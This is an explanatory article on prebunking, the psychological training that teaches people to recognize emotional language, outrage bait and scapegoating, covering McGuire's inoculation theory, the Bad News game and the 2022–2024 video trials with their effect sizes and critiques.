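# Training people to recognize emotionally manipulative and outrage-inducing rhetoric

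## What the training is and where it came from

Prebunking means warning and teaching people about misleading content before they see it. Psychologists developed it to complement fact-checking, which begins only after a claim has spread. Since about 2017, they have aimed it mainly at misinformation on social media. The lessons are short, often a one- to two-minute video or a simple browser game. Many cover methods of persuasion rather than particular false claims. These methods include language chosen to provoke outrage, and scapegoating, which means blaming a person or group for a complex problem they did not cause alone.

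One of the lessons is a 90-second animated video on emotional language, made by psychologists at the universities of Cambridge and Bristol with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. Sander van der Linden, one of the Cambridge psychologists, writes in CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* that each video in the series opens with a warning that someone may be about to try to manipulate the viewer's opinion. According to *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022), the videos then refute the technique and give a few mild examples of it, all fictitious, humorous and free of politics, so that no viewer feels that the lesson takes sides.

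Popular Science's *These psychologists found a better way to teach people to spot misinformation* gives an example of this wording in a headline that links baby formula to a "horrific outbreak" of a "terrifying disease among helpless infants" and ends with despairing parents. Without the adjectives and the parents, a claim about baby formula and disease would remain. The training teaches people to notice the emotional wording, not to judge whether that claim is true or false.

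### McGuire's inoculation theory

The warning, the refutation and the mild example all come from inoculation theory, a theory of persuasion that the American psychologist William McGuire developed at the start of the 1960s. McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) compared someone with such a sheltered belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first infection. This medical comparison gave the theory its name. More reasons in favour of the belief would not help much, because the holder thinks it obvious and pays them little attention. A weak attack has what McGuire called "shock value". It shows the holder that the belief is vulnerable and motivates them to prepare a defence.

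McGuire tested the idea on 168 psychology students, using four health beliefs that almost nobody around them questioned, which he called cultural truisms. One was that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and another was that everyone should see a doctor once a year. In one version of the defence, students read about 600 words that raised two objections to a belief and answered both in detail. One objection to the yearly check-up was that it would swamp medical facilities. In another version, they read only reasons for the belief. The students then read an attack of similar length and marked their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale.

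Beliefs that McGuire left alone averaged 12.44 points, while those attacked without any defence averaged 9.94. When students had first read answers to the same objections that the attack used, the average was 12.16. When the attack used new objections, the average was 9.96, so the defence gave no protection. Two earlier experiments had suggested otherwise. In one, Papageorgis and McGuire set out to show that refuting some objections would also protect a belief against others, and they reported a substantial benefit, according to the abstract reproduced in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021). Both of those experiments left days between defence and attack, while the later one ran everything in a single session. McGuire guessed that people need time to find arguments of their own, which is reasonable, but he offered this explanation only after seeing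 the results. It was therefore uncertain from the beginning whether a lesson protects people against material it did not cover, and much of the appeal of present-day training depends on whether it does.

Researchers still use "inoculation" to mean prebunking that combines a forewarning with a weakened example and its refutation. The forewarning is meant to create a sense of threat. In *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, Compton (2021) distinguishes the two: a forewarning is a piece of text, and threat is what the reader feels. Typically, the writer warns readers that their position is right but that others will present arguments strong enough to make them doubt it. For practice, the writer then raises an objection, such as that the data behind a conclusion are faulty, and replies that good research groups have checked those data repeatedly. This gives readers an answer to that objection and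 an example to imitate when they encounter a different one.

Researchers disagree about what the felt threat consists of. Older questionnaires measured it as something close to fear, but according to Compton, more recent work fits better with threat as a motive to prepare. More threat does not seem to bring more resistance, and there may be a threshold above which further alarm adds nothing. A plain warning should therefore be enough in a lesson, with no need to frighten people.

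McGuire doubted that all of his findings would apply to beliefs that people already know to be controversial, which are largely what modern training deals with. He reasoned that someone who holds such a belief needs no shock to see that it is open to attack, and might even avoid a refutation because it brings up the other side's best arguments. His first experiments concerned toothbrushing and chest X-rays, and were in print by 1961, before the United States sent large combat forces to Vietnam. Modern trainers, however, often give the theory a wartime origin. *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2021) traces it to official fears, during the Vietnam War, that foreign propaganda would brainwash American troops. McGuire did write of a "vaccine for brainwash", but only after those first experiments.

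### From single beliefs to techniques

Early researchers of online misinformation kept McGuire's aim of defending one belief at a time. In a 2017 experiment described by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, the belief was that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The researchers challenged it with a petition, supposedly with more than 30,000 signatures, denying that there was convincing evidence of harm. Some participants first read a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics on this subject. Others also read reasons to distrust the petition, such as that Charles Darwin was listed as a signatory. Researchers call this issue-based inoculation because the warning and the refutation concern a single claim or story.

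Training that addresses one false claim at a time is limited because nobody can write a separate lesson for every misleading story on the internet. Roozenbeek and van der Linden give this as the main reason for the turn to technique-based training, which teaches people to recognize a method of manipulation instead. One lesson might then cover many messages. Someone who has learned to recognize scapegoating, for example, might notice it in a post about bankers or one about refugees, even if the post was written after the lesson.

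The other attraction is that trainers do not have to rule on each fact. Facts are hard to settle in politics, and people who dislike a fact-checker's verdict can call the checker biased. Jon Roozenbeek, the lead author of the 2022 trials, says in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* that the videos "make no claims about what is true or a fact". Fact-checking also works poorly on messages that mislead without stating anything false. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) cite a newspaper headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but its wording implied that the vaccine had killed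 him, for which there was no evidence at the time. A trainer can point out that implication even though there is no false statement for a fact-checker to correct.

Someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and this is harder for some techniques than for others. A false dichotomy, which presents two options as if no others existed, has a fairly clear definition, but emotional language does not. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional wording is not always manipulative. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) concede the same about a 19-second successor to the first video.

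The shift to teaching techniques also changed the goal of a lesson. McGuire's lessons succeeded if students kept their existing beliefs. The emotional-language video defends no particular belief and succeeds if viewers sort messages correctly. Evidence that refutation protects a belief in toothbrushing is therefore only indirect evidence that a video can teach people to recognize outrage bait, so the new training needed its own tests.

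Whether the subject is a belief or a technique, training can be passive or active. Passive training gives people the counterargument in a text or video, while active training has them produce counterarguments themselves, usually in a game or quiz. The games fit this definition somewhat loosely. In *Bad News*, which the Cambridge group built with the Dutch organization DROG, the player acts as a fake-news producer and so practises manipulation more than replying to it. Producing counterarguments and playing the manipulator both take effort, which trainers hope will help people remember the lesson. But a game requires more time and willingness than most people will give. That was a large part of why the Cambridge and Bristol psychologists began work on videos with Jigsaw in mid-2020, since a video can run as an advertisement.

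### How researchers measure an effect

Most laboratory trials of the training are randomized. In the 2022 trials, researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either an inoculation video or a video of about the same length on freezer burn. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups much alike in age, politics, alertness and other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the video. If participants had chosen for themselves, the more watchful ones might have picked the training, and they would have scored higher even without it.

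Each participant then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions of similar content and length, and which one a participant saw was again random. The manipulative version uses the technique taught in the lesson, and the honest version does not. These labels refer only to the technique, so a manipulative post may be accurate and an honest post may be emotional.

Participants marked on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a post was manipulative. The researchers' main interest was in discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of manipulative and honest items. Some invented figures show how it behaves:

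| | Average rating of manipulative items | Average rating of honest items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Person who has learned the technique | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Person who has become warier of everything | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The third person gives manipulative items the highest ratings in the table but discerns no better than the untrained person, so ratings of manipulative items alone are a poor measure of skill. Discernment can rise because people rate manipulative items higher or because they rate honest ones lower. The discernment score doesn't show which happened, so a careful report also gives both averages. When participants rate how trustworthy a post is, or whether they would share it, researchers instead subtract the average for manipulative items from the average for honest ones, so that a higher score is always better.

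Now suppose that the first two rows are the averages of two whole groups. The trained group is ahead by half a point, but whether that is a lot depends on how much individuals differ among themselves. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one person's score from the group average. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, expressed in standard deviations. If discernment scores have a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups, then

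d = (2.5 − 2.0) / 1 = 0.5.

If the scores were spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 2, the same half-point difference would give a d of 0.25. The measure is useful because it allows rough comparison between experiments with different scales.

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average trained person does better than about 69 percent of the untrained group. If one person is picked at random from each group, the trained person will have the higher score about 64 times in 100, so the two groups overlap heavily. The d value also doesn't show how long the difference lasts, or whether it would appear outside a test in which someone asks about manipulation.

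### Who uses it and who disputes it

Jigsaw moved the videos from laboratory studies to public campaigns. In 2022 it prepared a campaign in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic against hostile stories about Ukrainian refugees, and Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. The British Cabinet Office helped to develop a game about COVID-19 misinformation, and the US State Department helped to develop one about political polarization. The same people often build and test the training, which is a reason to look for tests by others. Jigsaw, for example, has funded some of the Cambridge research, and one of its staff is an author of the 2022 trials.

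One group of critics, whose preprint the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized, argues that learning to spot emotional manipulation is not enough to help people tell true content from false. Other critics suspect that the training makes people more distrustful of news in general, including honest reporting.

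## Deciding which rhetoric people should learn to flag

Before a trainer can write a lesson or a test, someone has to sort example messages into manipulative and honest ones. If two trainers would sort them differently, a trainee's score depends partly on who wrote the answer key. Published descriptions are loose enough to allow such disagreement. For example, Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the target of their emotional-language video as emotionally manipulative rhetoric that evokes outrage, anger or other strong emotions, but they don't say what makes it manipulative.

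*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) defines loaded language more helpfully, as words with a strong emotional implication that a writer uses to persuade an audience that an argument is valid. Because this definition ties the wording to the argument, it can be used to treat emotional language as manipulative when it replaces or distorts the reasons for a claim, but not when it accompanies adequate reasons. A post that calls a new vaccine "sickening" and offers no evidence of harm replaces reasons with disgust. One that calls two burglaries "a reign of terror" gives a reason but exaggerates it.

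*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) defines moral outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust that people feel when they perceive a moral transgression. The study measured it through readers' reactions, such as clicks on Facebook's Anger button. A trainer cannot label messages that way, because a post about abortion may enrage one reader and please another. It is more practical to judge the text alone and label a message as outrage-provoking if it presents something as a moral offence, points to an offender, and uses stronger wording than the facts it reports support. The third condition is needed because every accusation meets the first two.

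To label a message as scapegoating, a trainer has to know something about the other causes of the problem it describes. Suppose a school has lead in its drinking water because the pipes are old, the council put off replacing them and inspectors rarely came. A post that blames the whole problem on families who recently moved to the town is scapegoating, even if its tone is polite. A post that blames the water company for hiding a test result is not scapegoating if only the company hid it. Trainers can avoid most disputes by choosing problems with several causes that nobody contests.

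These techniques overlap with one another and with name-calling, which Bruns and colleagues limit to labels for a person or group. They did not ask independent coders to confirm that their examples of each technique were distinct, which they acknowledge is a weakness. Trainers can avoid it with little effort by having two people label every message separately, then rewriting or dropping the messages on which the two disagree.

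### When an appeal to emotion is fair

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992) that appeals to pity, fear and popular feeling are legitimate in some arguments and fallacious in others. Whether an appeal is legitimate depends largely on whether the emotion is relevant to the conclusion. Pity for a defendant with small children may be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. Walton still thought such appeals call for caution, because their strong effect on an audience can hide how little evidence there is.

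Van der Linden and colleagues say their Instagram trial assumes that the appeal to emotion is a fallacy and therefore problematic by definition. They cite an earlier work by Walton for this strict assumption. They also admit that content can be emotional without being fallacious, which is closer to Walton's own position.

A trainer can turn that position into two questions about an emotional message. Does the emotion fit the facts that the message gives? And would the message still offer a reason to accept its conclusion if it were rewritten in neutral words? If the answer to either is no, the message is manipulative, because its reasons are distorted (the first question) or missing (the second). Both questions concern the facts as the message reports them, so the trainer doesn't have to fact-check it first.

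### One story in four versions

Suppose the water company found lead above the legal limit in the school's taps in January but didn't tell parents until April. The two true messages below report this, and the two false ones deny that the level was ever too high.

| Version | Message | Result of the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| True and calm | The water company found lead above the legal limit in the school's taps in January. It told parents in April. | Honest. There is no emotional wording to examine. |
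| True and angry | The water company knew in January that our children were drinking lead, and it kept quiet until April. This is a disgrace, and someone must answer for it. | Honest. The anger fits a three-month silence, and the dates support the conclusion in neutral words too. |
| False and calm | Tests this year found no lead above the legal limit in the school's taps. | Honest in its wording, although false. |
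| False and angry | The taps never went over the limit. Hysterical parents are lying about lead to get attention, and they are terrifying your children. | Manipulative. Nothing in the message shows that the parents lied, and without the insults only a bare denial remains. |

The questions identify only one of the two false messages. They would also miss an angry post that invented a bribe to an inspector, because the anger would fit the invented bribe. A true message can also fail the questions. If the parents added that "these monsters want our children dead", they would be claiming a motive that the dates do not support. Trainers therefore need to label anger, manipulation and falsehood separately in their notes.

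### How much more outrage misinformation carries

Trainers have some reason to start with emotional language, because misinformation contains more of it. In a 2022 study of more than 92,000 articles, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of ESADE Business School compared reliable news with fake news, conspiracy theories, junk science, rumours, clickbait and hate speech. The misinformation was ten times more negative in tone and relied 37 percent more on moral values. The first figure may exaggerate the difference, because reliable news was close to neutral and dividing by a number near zero produces a very large ratio. Some of the difference also comes from the choice of categories, since people recognize hate speech and clickbait partly by their style.

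McLoughlin and colleagues studied readers' reactions to about 1.06 million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, from 2017 and from 2020–2021. They classified a link as misinformation if professional organizations had rated its source as poor. In all four Twitter datasets, replies to links from poor sources were more likely to contain outrage, with odds 1.35 to 2.66 times as high (1.86 on average). The difference was in the same direction on Facebook. When the comparison was limited to links posted by the same users, the odds on Twitter were still 1.57 times as high, so angrier audiences are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But poor sources also publish true articles, and some readers may have been angry because an article was false.

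Even if these averages are right, outrage is a poor sign of falsehood. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 links are misinformation and that 20 percent of the trustworthy links provoke outrage. The odds that a trustworthy link provokes outrage are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.86 gives odds of 0.465 for a misinformation link, or a probability of about 32 percent. So about 16 of the 50 misinformation links and 190 of the 950 trustworthy ones provoke outrage. A reader who flagged every link that provoked outrage would be wrong on 190 of 206, or 92 percent, and would miss 34 of the 50 misinformation links. If half of all links were misinformation, about 61 percent of the flagged links would be misinformation, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected from flagging at random.

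McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines much like the four versions of the water story. Fact-checkers had rated the headlines true or false, and the researchers used pilot tests to choose some of each kind that provoked outrage and some that did not. When 745 Americans rated the headlines' accuracy, outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Another 730 people rated how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the ones that provoked outrage, whether or not they were true.

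The headlines in those experiments differed in subject as well as in outrage. Bruns and colleagues instead reworded the same claims. They gave 5,121 people in five European countries eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false, and added persuasion techniques to five of them. On a six-point scale, loaded language lowered agreement by about 0.11 points, and by nearly the same amount for true and false claims. Name-calling lowered agreement with true claims by 0.35 points and with false ones by about half as much. Even without training, then, readers agreed less with true claims when the wording was heated. The result may not apply to real outrage bait, because the loaded phrases were mild ("It is foolish to…") and the versions with techniques were longer and harder to read.

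Bruns and colleagues conclude that lessons should prioritize name-calling, appeals to authority and false dichotomies, and that loaded language may deserve less emphasis. The sharing experiment gives a reason to keep emotional language in the lesson, because outrage can spread a claim without making it more believable. Their advice would be sensible if the only harm were that people believe false claims. The scapegoating video added less in the 2022 trials, possibly because participants who had seen no training already recognized scapegoating better than most of the other techniques.

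### Whether misleading messages have surface marks

The philosopher Dan Williams disputes that misinformation has any marks that people could learn to recognize. In his Boston Review review of van der Linden's book *Foolproof*, he argues that a claim's truth depends on how the world is, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the claim or the rhetoric around it. The book lists six marks of misinformation, including emotion, polarization, conspiracy theories and attempts to discredit opponents. Williams finds all four in reliable content too. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech plays on the emotions, almost any progressive movement could count as polarizing, and the claim that senior Catholic clergy conspired to hide child abuse is reasonable. *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation, and it plays on readers' fears by comparing misinformation to a dangerous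 virus.

Williams adds that effective misinformation tends to get past people's ability to detect it. Cherry-picking, for example, works because every fact is real and readers don't see how the facts were chosen. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford worries that if the test items in experiments share clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, people may get better at the test without getting much better at judging what they meet elsewhere.

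Van der Linden and colleagues make a more modest claim for their training than the one Williams attacks. They write that it lets people judge whether something is true "with better awareness of attempts to manipulate their feelings". On this account, recognizing a technique helps people judge truth but does not replace that judgment. They also count biased and misleading content as misinformation, whereas *Foolproof*, according to Williams, uses the term for straightforwardly false content. Wording matters more under the broader definition because content often misleads through its wording. Williams replies that misleading content, defined this broadly, is everywhere, including in mainstream news.

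The false and calm message about the water supports Williams. It could do more harm than any of the other three, since parents who believed it would let their children keep drinking the water, and a lesson on emotional language gives nobody a reason to doubt it. The false and angry message supports the more modest claim. A reader who notices the insults can set them aside and see that only a denial is left, which someone can check against the test results. The lesson doesn't show that the denial is false, but it does remove the reader's contempt for the parents as a reason to believe it.

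Readers who spot manipulative rhetoric may not go on to check whether the content is true. In a preprint summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, critics from Cornell and MIT argue that spotting emotional manipulation is not enough for telling true content from false. They draw on five experiments with headlines based on both true and false news. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which the training improved both skills when trainers paired it with a reminder to think about accuracy. If recognizing manipulation is only an input to judging truth, a lesson probably has to ask people to judge truth as well.

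Messages that are both true and angry cause trainers the most trouble. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that even when emotional content is not fallacious, people should recognize that a writer could present the same content without exploiting emotion. That standard is too broad, because almost any heated message has a calm equivalent. The parents' post has one too, and it counts in the post's favour that the case against the company still holds in the calm version, because this shows that the anger was not a substitute for evidence. But the calm version only reports the delay. It omits the parents' claim that the delay was a wrong for which someone should answer, and anger is an ordinary way to express that claim. Teaching readers to mistrust such posts would hurt people with real grievances and make the company's calm denial look better by comparison.

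Trainers can discourage people from flagging every emotional post by including justified anger among the honest examples, both in the lesson and in the test. In the 2022 trials, the honest posts were neutral counterparts of the manipulative ones. If the neutral posts contain no emotional wording, someone who flags every emotional post gets full marks, and even counting false alarms will not reveal the mistake.

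## Building the lesson as a game or a short video

After choosing the techniques and labelling the examples, a trainer has to present them in a form that people will finish. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lists three common forms: games, short texts or infographics, and videos of about a minute. A game gives people more practice, but a video can reach more people.

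### Playing the manipulator

In *Bad News*, the player starts with a few tweets and tries to build a fake-news empire. According to the game's description, quoted in PC Gamer's *Bad News browser game aims to help players identify fake news*, the player should "drop all pretense of ethics" and gather followers while slowly acquiring false credibility as a news site. Two on-screen meters track followers and credibility.

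On each turn the player sees a short text or image, such as a headline or a meme, and chooses among several reactions. According to San Diego State University's fake-news toolkit, both meters rise when the player picks what a real producer of disinformation would. Propaganda Critic's *Bad News!* explains that a player whose lies are too obvious, or who misreads the mood of the audience, loses the game. The player therefore has to find messages that are manipulative but believable, and these are also the messages most worth recognizing.

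The game awards a badge for each of six techniques. Impersonation means pretending to be someone credible, and emotion means choosing images and content likely to provoke strong feelings. Polarization means exploiting divisions between left and right, and conspiracy means inventing a believable conspiracy theory. Discrediting means attacking critics and undermining fact-checkers, and trolling means provoking people online. Scapegoating has no badge, and the closest technique is discrediting, which *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) describes as deflecting blame. But someone can deflect blame onto a critic without blaming anyone for a complex problem, so a trainer who uses the game would have to teach scapegoating separately.

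Some turns can fool the player too. Digital Trends describes an early task in which the player impersonates an authority figure by choosing a tweet. The player then sees a message saying that most readers skim over the misspelling in the name "Donald J Turnp". Players who missed it themselves learn from experience how easily the trick works.

A turn on emotion might go as follows, with invented posts scored by the game's rules. The player has 30 followers and learns that a water company has found lead above the legal limit in a school's taps.

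| Post the player can choose | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead found above the legal limit in school's taps | Little or no gain | A fake-news producer would not settle for an honest report. |
| HEARTBREAKING: they are poisoning our little ones and NOBODY cares | Followers and credibility rise | The post keeps a true core and adds a motive and a despair that the facts do not support. |
| Water company has killed every child in town | Credibility falls | Anyone in the town can see that it is false. |

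The calm report and the heartbreaking post start from the same fact, so a player who compares them can see what the wording adds. If the player picks the honest post, the game politely discourages the choice. In one case Daily Dot describes, an on-screen message praised the player for using real news but added that "It's often better to blow an existing story way out of proportion." Daily Dot also notes that the game works on the player's own feelings by dismissing a following of 30 as "nothing".

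This scoring doesn't teach players to tell justified anger from manufactured anger, since their only aim is to grow. A trainer building a similar game could add a fourth post that is angry but supported by the facts, and have the player explain how it differs from the heartbreaking one.

*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes *Bad News* as a game that gives players warnings and weakened doses of each technique, and leaves much of the refuting to them. In a trial with 196 people, *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) found that players improved more at spotting techniques in 18 fake headlines than people who played an unrelated game. But *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported four replications in which the game lowered belief in true tweets almost as much as in false ones.

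*Harmony Square*, a game about political polarization that the US State Department helped develop, uses the same role reversal. The player stirs up conflict among the residents of a peaceful neighbourhood instead of building a news site. It therefore deals more directly with rhetoric that turns one group against another, while *Bad News* covers more of the ways a false news source gains an audience. The British Foreign Office helped release *Bad News* in 15 languages, according to the University of Cambridge's *Bad News Game* page.

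### Taking two videos apart

A video has to deliver the warning, the refutation and the harmless example without the viewer's participation. Two recent examples are the 19-second advertisement on emotional language that van der Linden and colleagues tested on Instagram, and a 50-second advertisement on scapegoating that Google and Jigsaw produced for the 2024 European elections with Moonshot, an organization that works against online harms.

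The lesson opens with a general warning. A companion to the scapegoating video begins, "We are all at risk of manipulation online right now," according to TIME. The Instagram video warns more narrowly about emotional manipulation on social media.

The refutation explains what the technique is and why it misleads. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes this part of a scapegoating lesson as a definition of the technique and a way to resist it. The viewer needs to understand that the speaker has left out other causes of the problem. Van der Linden and colleagues fault emotional language because emotion can steer people away from facts and evidence.

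The harmless example in the scapegoating video is a community that blames only tourists for the litter in its parks. The example works well because viewers can easily think of other causes, such as careless residents or too few bins. It also avoids the groups that politicians usually blame.

The Instagram video's fake headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer," is a weaker example because viewers can reject the claim as absurd without noticing the emotional word. "Terrifying" would also be a fair description if yoga did cause such a cancer. A headline about a small, real risk would show more clearly how wording can exaggerate, though some viewers might then remember the risk and forget the lesson.

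The 2022 videos put the refutation before the example. The election videos that Biddlestone and colleagues describe place the examples inside the refutation and end with a summary and a call to action. They also tell a story in which a detective looks for clues to manipulation in everyday scenes. None mentions an election, so the producers can reuse them. For Germany, France and Italy, the producers also made a 20-second version of each video, with a brief warning, the definition of the technique and fewer examples.

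### The laboratory trials of 2022

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five videos in six laboratory studies with 6,464 Americans. Each study tested one video and had about 1,080 participants. The test posts were adaptations of real manipulative messages, and four experts reviewed them. The posts covered topics that the videos did not, and the researchers blacked out the name and picture of whoever had supposedly posted them. Participants therefore had to apply the lesson to new subjects using only the text.

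Participants rated how manipulative and how trustworthy each post was, and how willing they would be to share it. The table gives each video's effect on discernment, as Cohen's d.

| Video | Recognizing the technique | Trustworthiness | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
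| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In every row, the effect is largest for recognition, the skill the lesson teaches most directly. For the emotional-language video, the effects on trust and sharing are at most about half as large. A d of 0.25 puts the average trained person above about 60 percent of the untrained group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. That is still useful for a 90-second lesson. For comparison, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a d of 0.20 for written tips on spotting false news, although those tips had a different target, false headlines.

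A year later, the researchers repeated the emotional-language study with 1,068 people and found larger effects of 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trustworthiness and 0.34 for sharing. They also varied the order of the three questions under each post, because judging whether a post is manipulative may make someone less willing to share it, which could make the video look more effective than it is. The order made no significant difference. However, each participant answered all three questions for ten posts, so after the first post everyone knew that the study was about manipulation. The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way if nobody had raised the subject.

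The scapegoating video had a clear but modest effect on recognition. Its effects on trust and sharing are less certain. Given the sample size, the margin of error on each d was about 0.12 in either direction, so the true effects could be zero or as large as those of the emotional-language video. A trainer can reasonably say that the video taught people to recognize scapegoating, but not that it changed what they trusted or shared.

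The researchers found no consistent sign that the videos worked better for people of a particular age, education level or political outlook. All participants were Americans paid by a commercial platform to take part, and they presumably watched more carefully than people do when an ad delays the video they wanted to see.

### The same lessons as YouTube advertisements

To test the emotional-language and false-dichotomy videos under those conditions, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran them as skippable YouTube advertisements aimed at American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30 percent of these viewers one question, which presented a headline and offered four answers, such as "emotional language", "a false dichotomy" and "none of these". Of the 22,632 people who answered, about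 half were from a control group with a similar demographic profile that had seen neither video.

Each answer was simply right or wrong, so the researchers compared percentages and not average ratings. They used Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, after converting each to an angle:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

with the angles in radians. The conversion is useful because a difference of five percentage points doesn't always mean the same thing. A rise from 50 to 55 percent gives an h of 0.10. A rise from 90 to 95 percent gives 0.19, because it removes half of the remaining errors. Near the middle of the scale, h is about twice the difference in proportions.

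Before the trial, the researchers set an h of 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. The overall effect was 0.09. The false-dichotomy video reached 0.13, but the emotional-language video reached only 0.05. On a question that half of untrained people get right, 0.05 means that about two or three more people in 100 answer correctly. The result was statistically significant because the sample was very large. Significance shows that the effect is probably real, but not that it is big enough to matter.

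Viewers of the video did somewhat better than others on two of the three emotional headlines, one about a sick patient who received "TERRIBLE" care and one about a "Horrific" television show. They did no better on the third, about an airline whose treatment of its passengers "will make you tear up". Perhaps the lesson made people alert to fear and outrage but not to sentimentality. Three headlines are too few to establish this, but a trainer who wants people to notice both kinds of appeal should include examples of both.

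Every headline used one of the techniques, so the trial did not measure false alarms. A viewer who had learned to answer "emotional language" to everything would have looked well trained. The comparison was also less even than in the laboratory, because everyone in the trained group had chosen not to skip the advertisement. The control group never faced that choice, so it probably included many people who would have skipped it.

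Advertising can produce a small effect in many people cheaply. Each view of at least 30 seconds cost about five cents. Jon Roozenbeek told TIME that "You can't really expect miracles" from such a light intervention, and that researchers mainly debate whether the effect is large enough. For a public campaign, that depends on the cost per person. A trainer who needs a particular group to be good at the task cannot make up for a small effect by reaching more viewers.

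### Scapegoating in twelve EU countries

In September and October 2024, Biddlestone and colleagues tested the election videos in a survey of 19,735 people aged 45 or over in 12 EU countries, about three times as many participants as in the 2022 laboratory studies combined. Participants watched either a video on scapegoating, discrediting opponents or taking information out of context, or a minute of Lionel Messi's football highlights, and then judged short statements. One manipulative statement blamed failing local businesses on teenagers' online shopping addiction, while its honest counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction.

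Participants rated how manipulative each statement was, said whether they would share it, and picked a technique from four options: the relevant one, two decoys and "None of the above". Biddlestone and colleagues estimated the effects at about 0.08 to 0.38 (Cohen's d). The results for the scapegoating video depended heavily on the measure.

| Effect of the scapegoating video (d) | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
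|---|---|---|
| Naming scapegoating in manipulative items | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Answering "None of the above" for honest items | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Discernment in ratings of manipulativeness | 0.08 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Willingness to share manipulative items | 0.07 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Willingness to share honest items | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Viewers of either version recognized scapegoating more often, but they also saw manipulation more often in honest items. The researchers calculated the score behind the upper figure of 0.38 by taking the percentage of manipulative items that a person named correctly and subtracting the percentage of honest items that the person answered correctly. Someone who makes no mistakes therefore scores 100 − 100 = 0, while someone who calls everything scapegoating scores 100 − 0 = 100. Because the score rises when people wrongly flag honest items, a higher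 score doesn't show that they are better at telling manipulative items from honest ones.

The separate results for manipulative and honest items are more informative. Judging from the reported spread in the answers, the 50-second video led to roughly 14 more correct answers per 100 manipulative items and 8 fewer per 100 honest ones. This is a small overall gain if half of the items are manipulative, as in the test. If only one item in ten were manipulative, the same changes would mean about one more correct answer and seven more mistakes per 100 items.

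The mistakes may not show real suspicion, because ratings of the honest items' manipulativeness hardly changed. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the decoy answers, which the videos had not explained, may have confused people, or that viewers may have applied a newly learned label too widely. Both explanations fit the results. The ratings are better evidence of what people thought of the items, and the 50-second video's effect on those ratings was significant but very small (0.08).

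Viewers also became more willing to share both manipulative and honest items after the 50-second video on scapegoating. The increase was larger for honest items, so sharing discernment improved (d = 0.07). But this is a problem for a campaign trying to reduce the circulation of manipulative content, because people can spread more scapegoating even as their choices improve on average.

Moonshot concludes from the survey that the videos did not make viewers distrust accurate information. The ratings of honest items support that conclusion, but the multiple-choice answers do not. Moonshot also estimates that the advertising campaign helped at least 1.5 million people to recognize manipulation. It got this number by multiplying the average improvement in a one-question YouTube survey, 1.53 percentage points, by the number of people who saw the videos. The YouTube survey had 304,565 respondents,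 so chance is a smaller concern than the assumption that people who answered the survey learned as much from the videos as those who ignored it.

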